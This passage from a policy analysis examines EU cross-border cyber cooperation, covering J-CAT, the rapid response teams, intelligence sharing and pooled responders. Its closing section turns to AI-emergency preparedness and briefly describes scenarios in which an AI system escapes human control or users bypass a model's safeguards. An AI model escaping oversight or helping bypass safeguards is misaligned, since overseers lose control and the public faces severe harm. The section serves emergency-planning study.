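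In its first six months the taskforce completed 9 operations and had 17 more in progress. An action against illegal markets on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, led to 17 arrests and took down more than 410 hidden services. Another targeted people who bought plane tickets with stolen card details. It involved 45 countries and more than 60 airlines, and led to 118 arrests. Europol counts 3 completed operations in 2014 and 25 in 2021.

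J-CAT has since contributed to larger campaigns, including the February 2024 operation against the ransomware group LockBit. Police dismantled 34 servers in that operation, according to Agence Europe's *Eurojust and Europol identify issues relating to data volume*. J-CAT also helped coordinate the national investigations in Operation Endgame, a series of actions against malicious software. Ten countries took part in the November 2025 round, which targeted infrastructure used to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025). Police took down another malware service in June 2026.

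These numbers should be read with some care. Troels Oerting, one of Reitano's co-authors, had been director of Europol's cybercrime centre, so Reitano and colleagues were partly assessing their own work. They also write that the taskforce looked for "quick wins" at the start to build support, so its first months probably looked better than an average period would. National police made the arrests, some of which would have happened without the taskforce. The founders also acknowledged that suspects in Russia were largely out of reach and that dark web markets appeared faster than police could close them.

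Other forces were nevertheless willing to commit staff to the arrangement. By October 2024, 24 agencies from 20 countries had officers there, according to HSD Foundation's *Cybercrime week at Europol Headquarters in The Hague* (2024). Each agency gives up an experienced detective, which few would do for ten years without getting something back.

### Why police can pool

Police forces need one another to finish cross-border cases. If the victim is in Spain, the server in the Netherlands and the suspect in Romania, no single force can collect the evidence and make the arrest. A national cyber response team needs its neighbours less, because it can often repair a hospital's network by itself, even if slowly.

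J-CAT's members can also pass over an investigation in which their governments' interests clash, or drop one that is making no progress. A body that responds to emergencies cannot easily turn down a country in the middle of a crisis. Joining J-CAT also takes few staff, because a police force posts one or a few officers to The Hague and keeps the rest of its cybercrime unit at home. Detectives prepare evidence for open court, so secrecy is less of an obstacle for them than for intelligence officers.

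The founders also set up J-CAT as a taskforce of states, hosted and supported by Europol but not run by it. Governments would probably have liked the same arrangement in the Joint Cyber Unit. Europol provides the secretariat, analysts and secure connections, and pays for operational meetings. The member countries decide which cases to take on, and one of them manages each investigation. Reitano and colleagues explain that this kept the legal framework flexible. For example, Europol had no operational agreement with Russia, but one member state could approach the Russian police on behalf of the group. The arrangement also made room for non-EU countries. The United States alone had four agencies in the taskforce in 2022.

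J-CAT has some features of a standing joint team, because its officers work side by side every day. Raids are coordinated, but each country's police carry them out under its own law. Governments have posted officers to J-CAT and given it some influence over priorities, but no power to arrest or search.

### The military centre

The third attempt has gone much less well. Germany leads a PESCO project for a Cyber and Information Domain Coordination Centre (CIDCC), a standing multinational military staff. In 2022, the Commission and the High Representative proposed an EU Cyber Defence Coordination Centre (EUCDCC) that would build on the CIDCC and combine information about attacks on networks, interference with radio signals and attempts to influence public opinion.

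Only four states belonged to the CIDCC in August 2023: Germany, France, Hungary and the Netherlands (Kozioł, 2023, *EU Still Limited in Cyberdefence Capabilities*). Only 18 of the 27 member states had joined a new network of military response teams, which the European Defence Agency had launched later than planned. By contrast, 25 took part in a PESCO project that makes it easier to move troops across Europe.

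In mid-2026 PESCO still listed the CIDCC among its open projects. The EU centre was only at the planning stage in January 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since begun work. There is no public record of results to compare with those of the police operations or the CRRT missions.

Keeping a group small does not by itself make pooling work. A team of ten can test the Moldovan government's servers whether six states support it or twenty, but a centre that promises a Europe-wide military picture is of little use until many armed forces contribute information, and each has a reason to wait for the others. Another cause, according to Kozioł, was that states willing to cooperate could already do so through NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which had a longer record and was attracting countries from outside the alliance, including South Korea and Ukraine.

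### Who and what the small groups leave out

A common objection is that voluntary groups leave out the weakest states. Joining the CRRTs means assigning trained experts for a year, which is hardest for countries that have too few. Ireland, where criminals crippled the health service in 2021, is not a member. Members gain protection, and their experts also learn from one another on deployments, as Schuetze and Daukšienė found. If the same countries take part every year, the gap between them and the rest could widen.

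Membership does not closely match strength, though. Germany and France are outside the CRRTs, while Latvia and Slovenia are inside. Countries that have not joined can still get help, since the teams can assist any EU member state or partner country, and most of their missions have gone to countries outside the EU. But only countries that have joined get a seat on the CRRT Council. In the invented case of the hospital attacks, Portugal could ask for the team but, unlike Slovenia, would have no say in where it goes.

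EU money may bring in some of the missing countries, but probably not all. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, groups of at least three member states can set up regional cyber hubs to share threat information, and the EU pays up to 75% of the cost. *Cyber Solidarity in the Making* (Alatalu, 2025) found that the Nordic and Baltic countries had agreed to contribute to a hub in Denmark, while other countries had no such plans. Some of the experts Alatalu interviewed doubted that more entities were needed and worried about duplication. EU money can also reach countries that belong to no group. *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* (Pup) describes how the EU sent Moldova its reserve of private responders before the September 2025 election.

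The more serious objection is that none of the smaller groups connects all four cyber communities, which was the purpose of the Joint Cyber Unit. The CRRTs come closest. Latvia sent people from both its civilian response team and a National Guard cyber battalion to Armenia, and the project works with ENISA, CERT-EU and the EU's diplomatic service, but it has no regular place for detectives. J-CAT has detectives, and a representative of the EU's agency for prosecutors attends its weekly meetings, but technicians from national response teams are not members. After an attack on a hospital, one group might restore the systems while the other looked for the criminals, and they would have no standing arrangement for deciding whether to wipe a disk or keep it as evidence.

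Raik, Berzina and colleagues (2021), in *Not Yet Fit for the World*, saw the same problem across EU security policy. The EU had added military, cyber and intelligence tools piece by piece, under different institutions and decision procedures, and was finding it increasingly hard to connect them. Every new group of willing states adds another arrangement to connect to the rest.

Supporters of small groups can reply that the Joint Cyber Unit would have connected the armed forces only loosely, and that in the end it connected nobody. They can also argue that a small group can include several professions. The twelve CRRT governments could add a detective to their team without asking the other fifteen member states, and J-CAT already accepts contributions from outside the police case by case. But after years of operation, neither has made the other's specialists regular members. Cooperation between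 countries within one profession may be easier than cooperation between professions, even in a small group of countries that trust one another.

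## Whether states would share secret information in a joint unit

Professions find it hard to work together partly because each hesitates to share some of its information with the others. The Commission expected a common platform to lead to information sharing, while ministers wanted to build trust first.

Much of the information a response team needs is not secret. National teams already swap samples of malicious code and the addresses of attackers' servers. The dispute is about the secret information, such as how a government found out about an attack and who it thinks is behind it.

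### Originator control

Intelligence services share material under originator control, the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it. Suppose the Dutch service sends INTCEN, the EU's intelligence centre, a report that criminals have broken into a program used by hospitals. An analyst at INTCEN realises that a Slovenian hospital runs the program, but she can't forward the report to the Slovenian response team without asking the Dutch service, which may agree, refuse, or write a shorter version that leaves out anything pointing to its source. The shorter version may be enough, since the hospital mainly needs to know what to switch off. But if she asks on Friday night and the answer comes on Monday, the hospital stays exposed over the weekend.

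The rule becomes more awkward when analysts combine reports. An assessment that draws on reports from five services carries five sets of conditions, and the strictest set determines who can read the full text unless the analyst removes the material it covers.

Von der Leyen's call to move to "need to share" conflicts with originator control, which the EU cannot simply abolish. Article 346 TFEU allows a government to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Intelligence services would probably also share less if they lost control of what they sent, so originator control makes some sharing possible. Response teams use a milder version, the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender marks a message with a colour. Red restricts it to the people addressed, while green lets them pass it on within their professional community, so a green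 warning can reach hundreds of technicians without anyone asking permission.

### Clearances and separate networks

EU classified information has four levels. From the second level upwards, a reader needs a security clearance, which national authorities grant after a background check that can take months. The engineer who knows a hospital's systems best may work for a contractor and have no clearance.

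Classified reports also have to stay on approved networks. An officer can't copy one onto the laptop a technician is using to clean infected machines, and two organisations' approved networks may not connect to each other. In *Opinion 02/2023* (2023), the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, recalled its earlier finding that incompatible systems had hindered secure communication among the EU's own institutions. A shared platform with enough funding could remove most of this obstacle.

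### What a warning gives away

Raik and colleagues argue that sharing intelligence differs from other kinds of cooperation because services must protect their human and technical sources and conceal how much they know at a given moment. Anyone who reads a warning that attackers will strike on Friday can infer that somebody has access to the attackers' plans. If the warning leaks, the attackers change their methods and the service may lose a source that took years to develop.

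Governments that hack others have more to hide. An intelligence service that has broken into the attackers' computers may have a complete list of victims, but sharing it would raise the question of how the service got it. The service may also have got in through a software flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. If it reports the flaw to the CSIRTs Network, the manufacturer will fix it, which protects hospitals across Europe but closes the service's way in.

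Raik and colleagues also think the fear of leaks is justified, because foreign services have penetrated the intelligence or counterintelligence services of some EU and NATO countries.

### Evidence for a court

Police want to use what they know in open court, where the defence can ask where evidence came from and who has handled it. A tip from an intelligence service can therefore start an investigation but is often useless at trial, because explaining it would expose the source. When European police forces send information through Europol, they can partly solve this problem by attaching a code that forbids its use as evidence, or its transfer to anyone else, without their permission.

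Police are also limited in what they can share. In many countries they need a prosecutor's consent to share files from an open case, and the files contain personal data about suspects and victims. If Spanish police seize a server that lists infected computers in ten countries, the response teams in those countries will want the list the same day. But the police may first have to copy the server in a way a court will accept, then ask who is allowed to see the contents.

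### When the communities want different things

Better communication channels and faster security clearances would not resolve conflicting aims. Deciding whether to expel an intruder or keep watching him is already hard within one government. Suppose an intelligence service finds the server from which hackers control infected computers in the ministries of six member states. Each profession would value the server's address for a different reason.

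| Who learns the address | What they want to do with it | How long the others must keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Response teams | Block the server everywhere and warn the victims | Not at all |
| Police | Copy the server under a court order, then seize it | Until the raid, perhaps two weeks |
| Intelligence service | Watch which documents the hackers take | Months |
| Foreign ministry | Name the government responsible, together with partners | Until the statement is ready |
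| Armed forces | Search their own networks for the same hackers | Until they have finished the search |

If 27 response teams block the address, the hackers will see their connections drop and abandon the server, and neither the police nor the intelligence service will get what they wanted. If everyone waits for the intelligence service, six ministries will keep losing documents for months. It is also simpler for the service not to mention the server at all, because a response team that knows about an intruder has a professional duty to warn the victim, and asking it to keep quiet puts it in a difficult position.

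A national government can settle a conflict between police who want to act on an address and an intelligence service that wants to keep it secret, because its ministers can order the police to wait or the service to release the address. National arrangements such as the Dutch joint cell can work this way. Nobody in the EU has authority over both a French intelligence service and a Greek response team. The Commission's plan relied on agreed roles and procedures, and it involved intelligence services only indirectly, through INTCEN. A rule requiring a service to release an address after, say, ten days would have helped, but the service would have had to admit that it had the address.

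### Twenty-seven states make 351 pairs

Trust develops between pairs of services. Estonian officers may know their Finnish colleagues well but have never worked with the Portuguese. The 27 member states form 351 pairs (27 × 26 / 2). If every state sent one body from each of the four cyber communities, the unit would have 108 bodies and 5,778 pairs.

One advantage of the Commission's plan was that a platform needs far fewer connections, since each state needs one link to the centre instead of 26 links to the other states. But a platform does not make reports more confidential, because a report shared with everyone on it still reaches 26 other states, and carelessness in any one of them could expose it.

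The risk of a leak grows quickly as more states receive a secret. Suppose one state sends a secret report to all the others in its group, and each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking it within a year, whether through a spy, a hacked network or a talkative official.

| Group | States | Pairs | Chance that the report leaks within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 2 | 1 | 2% |
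| Five Eyes (the English-speaking intelligence alliance) | 5 | 10 | 8% |
| European services that began pooling assessments in 2001 | 7 | 21 | 11% |
| Members of the CRRTs | 12 | 66 | 20% |
| EU | 27 | 351 | 41% |

The 2% figure is invented, and real services are not equally careful, so one bad recipient may account for most of the risk. In late 2025, officials were worried about Hungary. According to TVP World's *EU plans spy hub as Trump cuts intelligence aid*, some governments feared sharing secrets across borders, especially as pro-Russian voices grew louder in Budapest. Charter 97 (2025) reported that large states such as France were cautious too. A sender who worries about one capital can leave it out, but not on a platform where everybody sees everything. The sender could instead remove so much detail from a report that it hardly matters who reads it. Raik and colleagues similarly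 write that joint assessments can become vague when many parties have to agree on them.

This helps explain why intelligence cooperation is usually bilateral, and why even NATO restricts the flow of intelligence. But large groups also have an advantage, because the two states in any of the 351 pairs might each hold part of the evidence of the same attack, like the teams in Vienna and Lisbon that each see a few odd logins. European police keep some of this benefit when they compare DNA profiles across borders. The system returns only a match or no match, and the officer then asks the other country for the name. A unit that compared server addresses this way could have found connections without showing each state's material to all the others.

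### What reaches INTCEN

Nobody publishes how much each member state contributes to INTCEN, so the evidence is limited to what officials say and what the centre can do. Its staff work mostly with open sources and finished reports from national services, and do not regularly receive raw material such as intercepted messages.

In 2026 two senior officials from European intelligence agencies told Politico that national services still preferred to keep their most sensitive information to themselves. "We are partners, but we are not friends," one said, according to *Potajno se gradi veliki europski špijunski centar*, an account of the story in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list. Kaupo Rosin, the head of Estonia's foreign intelligence service, supported closer cooperation but not a European spy agency. His Finnish counterpart, Juha Martelius, warned that the EU treaties do not provide for Brussels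 to manage national intelligence work.

These officials were reacting partly to a plan of von der Leyen's, which the press reported in November 2025, for a unit in the Commission's secretariat to pool intelligence from national services. In Loba, *This is not the time to create illusions of security*, a sceptic from outside the institutions called the idea ineffective and even dangerous. National capitals and the EEAS also resisted it, and the Commission scaled it back considerably. The EEAS then planned to give INTCEN its own personnel department and computer systems. These changes would help INTCEN handle the intelligence it receives, but would not oblige anyone to send more.

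The history of INTCEN is more encouraging. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the spy agencies of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom began to pool classified assessments, according to The Irish Times' *EU to set up new intelligence unit under Ursula von der Leyen* (2025). These seven services were willing to share and feared the same threat, and they had already practised talking to one another in the Club of Bern, an informal forum of European services that dates from the Cold War. Other member states joined later, and in 2011 the arrangement moved into the EU's diplomatic service. Raik and colleagues consider the EU's naval mission against pirates off the Horn of Africa perhaps the best example of the EU collecting intelligence that was useful in an operation. That mission also involves secrets, but no member state has an interest in protecting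 the pirates.

### What response teams and their governments report

The CSIRTs Network has a more open culture. An official interviewed for the study of the EU's cybersecurity strategies said that trust was high in some circles of response teams, and that their members shared quite a lot of information, though informally. Informal exchange is quick, but it leaves few records for an auditor to count, and officials in countries outside the circle may never hear of it.

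The audit evidence is less favourable. The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that EU institutions, bodies and agencies did not systematically share important cybersecurity information with one another, even when they were required to. Distrust between states cannot explain this, because the institutions are a fairly small and similar group with few secrets from one another. The duty to share was also not enough on its own.

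In September 2026 the same auditors reported that insufficient information sharing was the main weakness in the EU's response to large cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *EU nicht genug gegen Cyberangriffe gewappnet* describes one of their cases. In September 2025 attackers hit an IT company whose systems handled passengers at several European airports, and airlines had to check in some passengers by hand. The auditors found that Germany, Belgium and Ireland had not properly reported the attack to ENISA or the other member states, although its effects were considerable.

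The Commission had designed the Joint Cyber Unit for incidents much like this one, which affected three member states through one supplier. Secrecy only partly explains the silence. Member states may withhold a report that they consider classified or harmful to national security, and the auditors criticised such rules for slowing the flow of information. But the attack was already public, because passengers were queuing. The governments may have thought some details too sensitive to pass on. They may also have seen little use in reporting, or have been unsure who should do it. A platform with an agreed procedure might have helped to clarify who should report.

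According to Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026), the auditors found that the EU had not yet formally defined how the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe work together, and that some member states were still putting the 2022 cybersecurity directive into effect. George-Marius Hyzler, the court member responsible for the audit, said the networks lose much of their value without timely and usable information.

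### Paying states to share

The Commission has also tried to use funding to encourage sharing. When it proposed the Cyber Solidarity Act in April 2023, it acknowledged that member states might not share a "sufficient amount" of information about threats through the planned cross-border hubs. Under its proposal, a national monitoring centre would receive EU funding only if it committed to joining a hub, and the members of a hub would have to promise to share a "significant amount of data". The European Court of Auditors welcomed these conditions but noted that a centre that took the money and then failed to join a hub would not have to repay what it had received in its first two years.

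It is too early to say whether the funding works, because the two hubs that the auditors examined, ATHENA and ENSOC, had not started operating at the time of the 2026 audit. Delays in buying equipment had held them up. According to Eunews, the wider system still lacked the cooperation agreements, technical standards and common classification system it needed.

### Does trust have to come first?

Supporters of a joint unit can reasonably reply to sceptics that people learn to trust one another by working together, so governments that wait for trust before starting joint work may wait a very long time. Europol supports this argument, since police forces posted detectives to a shared office there and have kept them there for years.

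Governments also tried the sceptics' approach, relying on the existing networks for five years, and the auditors still called the exchange of information insufficient. But national secrecy laws and originator control would have slowed a common platform too.

Joint work has built trust when the same small group of people met week after week on cases they all wanted to solve. The Commission's plan included exercises and an office in Brussels, but experts from the different communities would have shared that office mainly in emergencies, when they would have had little time to build trust. A few permanent posts for officers from willing states would have been a better start. Even then, the officers would probably have shared technical details and police leads much more readily than intelligence.

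The Commission still hopes that closer contact will produce sharing. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger) reports that the Commission's January 2026 package would have ENISA take an active part in both civilian networks and help build common repositories. Using ENISA is more modest than creating a new platform, and the technicians already know the agency, but the repositories would still contain only what members contribute.

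### Figures that would settle the matter

Both sides argue from impressions because the figures are secret or poor. The 2025 EU Cyber Census, the EU's review of cyber defence cooperation, is classified apart from its executive summary (Hublet, 2026, *EU Cyber Census 2025*). ENISA publishes statistics on incident reports and has presented them to the CSIRTs Network. In *Incident Reporting* (2026), published by Austria's response team, CERT.at, a participant in the network pointed out that readers could not compare the bars in ENISA's chart, because most covered a year and the last four covered only a quarter each.

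A good measure of sharing would start from incidents that turned out to affect several member states, as the auditors did with the airports, and count how many of them each government reported and how many hours it took. The number of reports each state sends to INTCEN and to the CSIRTs Network every year would also help, but less, because a state could raise its count by sending trivia. If governments refused to be named, the EU could publish the counts without names, which would at least show whether five states supply nearly everything.

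The hubs could then test the Commission's theory that a shared platform produces sharing. If the members of ATHENA and ENSOC report faster and in more detail after the hubs open, and their neighbours outside the hubs do not, the theory is right, at least for groups of that size. If the members install the equipment and keep sending the same few reports, the sceptics were right that the lack of a platform was not the problem. Someone would have to start recording the reports before the hubs open, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier figures from informal messages.

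## Whether a shared pool of experts helps in a Europe-wide crisis

Whether a shared pool of experts would make Europe safer depends mostly on how many countries are in trouble at the same time. A warning can go to 27 governments at once, but an expert can only work on one network at a time. Even if governments had shared all their secrets, the Joint Cyber Unit would have drawn its Rapid Reaction teams from people who already worked for national authorities. Supporters thought Europe would be safer if these people could go wherever they were needed, while sceptics saw one more layer of coordination over the same few specialists.

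### Few specialists to go round

In April 2023 the Commission estimated that the EU had been short of 260,000 to 500,000 cybersecurity professionals in 2022, when it needed about 883,000. The estimate is rough, as the wide range shows, and it covers every kind of security job, from configuring networks to checking compliance. It is therefore little help in judging the shortage of incident responders, the people a Rapid Reaction team needs.

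ENISA has struggled to hire even for the small office that runs the EU's existing pool. According to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the office had four permanent posts and about nine more that the Commission funded under a temporary agreement. The temporary contracts come only in certain grades, which makes it hard to attract senior people for sensitive work. Staff also leave more often, and their colleagues spend a lot of time training replacements.

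The shortage of experts gives a country with no forensic specialists a reason to want a pool, but it also gives a country with three good ones a reason to keep them at home.

### Pooling as insurance

A pool of experts works like fire insurance, in which many households pay a little so that the few whose houses burn down can rebuild. The following numbers are invented to show the effect. Assume that each of the 27 member states has a 10% chance of needing one outside team in any given month, and that one country's bad luck has nothing to do with another's. The chance that exactly *k* states need help in the same month is then

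C(27, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(27 − *k*),

where C(27, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* states out of 27. On average 2.7 states need a team. Adding up the chances for zero to seven states gives 99.6%, so seven shared teams fall short in about one month every 21 years. If each state kept its own spare team instead, Europe would need 27, and on average 24 of them would have nothing to do.

A common shock would occur if attackers exploited one flaw in a program that all 27 states use, and every state needed a team in the same week.

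| Shared teams | Months in which they are enough, if attacks are independent | States they can reach if all 27 need help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 11% |
| 5 | 95% | 19% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 37% |

In a Europe-wide crisis, seven teams cover about a quarter of the need. The shortfall is the 20 teams that pooling made unnecessary in ordinary months. Pooling therefore helps most with isolated incidents, like the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, and least in a crisis that hits everyone, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear of an EU emergency team.

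The real Joint Cyber Unit could have done worse than the results in the table, since its memoranda would not have been binding. A minister whose country's hospital systems were down would have called its experts home, and few voters would have objected.

The example assumes that all states are equally likely to need help. Suppose instead that ten states with weaker defences each have a 20% chance of needing help in a given month, and the other seventeen about 4%. Europe still needs 2.7 teams a month on average, and seven are still enough nearly all the time. But the ten weaker states now receive about three quarters of the help, while the stronger ones supply most of the experts. An insurer would charge the ten a higher premium, but the Commission's plan had no premium, so the stronger states would have had to take part out of solidarity, or because they feared that an attack on a neighbour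 would spread to them.

### Masks in 2020

Europe faced this kind of common shock at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The EU's Civil Protection Mechanism lets a country in an emergency ask the others for equipment and people. At the end of February 2020, Italy used it to ask for face masks. No member state offered any, and on 10 March Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, complained publicly about the lack of response. By then France had requisitioned masks and Germany had restricted mask exports, because both expected to need them within weeks.

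On 19 March the Commission created a common medical stockpile under rescEU, the EU's disaster reserve, with a starting budget of €50 million. By early May it had sent about 330,000 masks to Italy, Spain and Croatia. The head of Italy's civil protection service had said the country needed 90 million a month, so all the masks sent to the three countries would have lasted Italy less than three hours.

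The comparison understates how useful a stockpile can be, because the Commission had to fill this one during a worldwide shortage. A stockpile filled beforehand would have done better, and masks keep for years. Trained responders can't be stored the way masks can, so a standing reserve of people costs much more to maintain.

Help did arrive once the outbreak hit countries at different times. German hospitals treated more than 200 patients from neighbouring countries that spring, when they had empty beds and hospitals in northern Italy and eastern France did not. The same mechanism had also worked well in July 2018, when other countries sent seven planes, six helicopters and more than 360 firefighters to fight forest fires in Sweden. They could spare them partly because there were fewer fires than usual further south that summer. A shared pool can cope with a crisis that moves from country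 to country. Some cyberattacks spread this way, but an automated attack can hit all its targets on the same night.

### Freezers in November 2026

Europe's latest common cybersecurity shock began in October 2026, when hackers got into the remote controls of supermarket refrigeration systems in France and switched them to defrost or raised the temperature. The Paris prosecutor counted around 700 victims, according to Eastern Eye's *European supermarkets hit by second wave of freezer cyberattacks after France incident*. Similar attacks followed elsewhere on 1 and 2 November. The news agency AFP counted at least 11 affected European countries, as Exame's *Ciberataques a freezers atingem ao menos 11 países europeus* (2026) reported. Nobody has claimed responsibility, and one analyst quoted in the Exame article thought there was too little evidence to tie the incidents to a single attacker.

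Refrigeration technicians were in shortest supply, and seven elite teams of malware analysts could have done little in any of the affected shops. The chief executive of Sabcobel, a Belgian company that installs and maintains refrigeration systems, said in Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) that its staff were working through the night to disconnect the affected units. He added that a thorough repair requires physical changes to the equipment as well as new software. In Sweden, the supermarket chain ICA sent its 23 affected stores advice on logistics, IT security and food safety, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

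By contrast, most of the information was available before the second wave. France's cybersecurity agency issued its alert on 12 October, and Italy's agency described the weaknesses a day later: old installations, control panels open to the internet and faulty login checks. Most of Sabcobel's customers changed to a secure connection after the French attack, and only about 20 of the hundreds of systems it looks after were hit in November. That is one company's account, but it suggests that a warning from another country can protect those who act on it.

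Many did not act. The ICA stores that lost control of their freezers had connected them outside the chain's central network, and some of the Belgian victims were independent shopkeepers with their own equipment. ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que los ataques híbridos a supermercados deben ser una "llamada* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for cybersecurity, told the Parliament that countries could have prevented some of the incidents by fully applying existing EU rules. She also said the attacks had no significant effect on food supplies or public health. They were a mild common shock that countries can use to prepare for a worse one.

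A flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, caused another crisis that autumn. Many EU governments took their sites offline to stop hackers exploiting it, as Antena 3's *După frigidere, urmează electrocasnicele* reported in Romanian. Every government needed its own web administrators at the same time, so none could have lent them to a neighbour, but a single emergency fix from PHP's developers worked for all of them.

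### What countries have asked for

Governments received outside help with four incidents in 2025 through two EU programmes, according to ENISA's figures. The Cybersecurity Support Action, an older ENISA programme, supported the response to three of them. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a similar programme that uses private responders and became fully operational at the beginning of 2026, supported the response to the other.

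If all four requests came from member states, each state had about a 1.2% chance of asking for help in a given month, roughly an eighth of the rate in the insurance example. At that rate, two shared teams would have been enough in 99.6% of months. Requests are rare partly because of habit, since a ministry in trouble may call a company it already knows, and nobody has measured how often states need help. In November 2025 the Commission was still asking ENISA's management board members to act as "ambassadors" for the reserve, according to minutes published by ENISA (2026), which suggests that governments were not eager to use it.

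Governments were far keener on preventive work. Of the 145 services that ENISA delivered in 2025, 129 helped organisations prepare, mostly through penetration tests and exercises, and the other 16 were standing contracts for incident response. Governments had asked for 302 preparedness services that year, and ENISA had completed only about 60% of them by the time it wrote its report. An earlier factsheet by ENISA (2024) lists about 500 booked services, of which more than 340 had been delivered, and 26 of the 27 member states had used the programme.

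A shared pool of experts is much better suited to preparation than to emergency response, because preparation doesn't have to happen everywhere in the same week. A team that tests a Latvian hospital in March can test a Portuguese one in April. It may also find a flaw that would otherwise have hit many countries at once. The EU has in effect moved in this direction, since it can turn unused response hours into preventive work.

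### Can private firms fill the gap?

The reserve's strongest advantage over the Joint Cyber Unit is that it does not take civil servants away from their own country. It draws instead on 47 vetted companies (Poireault, 2026, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*). The Commission agreed to put €36 million into it (European Commission, 2025, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*). That is €12 million a year over three years.

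If a responder costs €2,000 a day, €12 million buys 6,000 days of work, or about 27 people working full time for a year, one for each member state. ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA to Operate EU Cybersecurity Reserve with €36 Million Budget* calls the sum more symbolic than structural and compares it with the estimated $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reserve is meant to pay for responders, not losses, but 27 people would still be too few for another attack on that scale.

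Companies that have promised hours to the reserve will usually have promised hours to banks, airlines and hospital groups too, and in a Europe-wide crisis all of these customers may need help at once. A binding contract moves the reserve up the queue and other customers down. During the crisis, the EU's money therefore changes who gets help first but doesn't add responders. Over several years it could add some, because a guaranteed income makes it easier for a company to hire and train people. To find out whether this happens, ENISA would have to ask its providers how many responders they employ and how many hours they have sold to others for the same emergency. That would be a more useful test of the reserve than the satisfaction scores in its annual report, where incident response got 5.0 out of 5 based on four cases.

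Speed is another problem. Before the Moldovan election of September 2025, ENISA used an exceptional procurement procedure to find responders for Moldova and Ukraine. The normal procedure would have taken too long, partly because officials must check who owns each company. The exceptional procedure worked for a single urgent case, but if 15 governments applied in one week, the small office in ENISA would have to compare their requests and answer each within 48 hours.

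More countries now share the pool as well. Ukraine has been able to call on it since June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026), and Moldova could already do so. There are good political reasons for this, but in insurance terms they are high-risk customers, because they face more attacks than most member states and those attacks can spill over. EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026) cites Russia's 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite network, which showed how far the EU and its neighbours depend on the same systems. A large Russian operation against Ukraine could therefore bring requests from Kyiv and several EU capitals at once.

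### One more layer, or one analysis for all

The member states warned in 2021 that the unit would duplicate existing work. The people who can explain an attack are usually the ones fighting it, so briefing another body takes them away from the infected machines. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2026) lists dispersed resources and approaches among EU bodies as one of the problems that the 2019 Cybersecurity Act was meant to fix. A unit with eleven participants, most of which already had meetings of their own, could easily have made that problem worse.

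Supporters can reply that the existing arrangement duplicates far more work, because 27 national teams may take apart the same malicious code at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each state needs three team-days to analyse an attack and seven to clean up. If all 27 work separately, they spend 270 team-days. If one team does the analysis and the others rely on it, they spend 192. This saves 78 team-days, more than the 70 that the seven shared teams could contribute by working for ten days without a break. When an attack hits every member state at once, a good shared analysis can therefore help more than the whole pool of visiting experts.

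The saving from sharing one analysis is smaller in practice, because national teams already swap samples through the CSIRTs Network. Two or three teams should still check the analysis, since a mistake in the only one would spread to 27 countries. Sharing also saves work only if national teams trust the result enough not to redo it.

The response to the freezer attacks offers evidence both for and against a shared pool. The Commission held two urgent meetings, one with ENISA, Europol and Commission departments and the other with the national crisis managers in EU-CyCLONe, according to UA.News' *European Commission convenes meetings over refrigeration cyberattacks*. The Joint Cyber Unit might have brought the police and the crisis managers into a single meeting. Yet without the unit, ENISA, the Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre and the two civilian networks had published a joint warning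 by 5 November, as WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reported. The warning came more than three weeks after the French alert, although national teams had sent out their own advice in the meantime.

Fear of duplication can also leave gaps. In late 2025 a working group of ENISA's board ranked a common scale for incident severity and civil-military cooperation as lower priorities, partly to avoid overlap with other forums. That was sensible for the scale, which the Council had assigned to EU-CyCLONe, but it is harder to defend for civil-military cooperation, because the civilian networks and the armed forces still had no agreed procedures for working together.

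## Proposals for joint bodies to handle AI emergencies

Responding to an AI emergency would require many of the same specialists as responding to a cyberattack. It would also require some who are harder to find, because the people who know how a particular AI model behaves mostly work for the company that built it. Since 2024, scientists, diplomats and governments have suggested ways for states to respond together, from a hotline to an agency with inspectors. Most of these proposals involve sharing warnings or agreeing on rules. Few would create a joint operational body, a standing body of several states that would itself investigate or help contain a serious incident.

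### What counts as an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how well the US government could handle sudden threats from AI in three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, so the developer can't recall a stolen model.

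In each scenario the harm could be severe, and the company that built the model cannot end the danger alone. For example, it can close the account of someone who used its model to design a pathogen, but it can't recover the pathogen. An AI emergency is therefore an event in which an AI system causes severe harm, or is likely to soon, and its operator cannot contain the danger alone.

Researchers disagree most about what counts as loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only systems outside anyone's control where regaining control "is either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, uses a broader definition.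 It covers any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and could be catastrophic.

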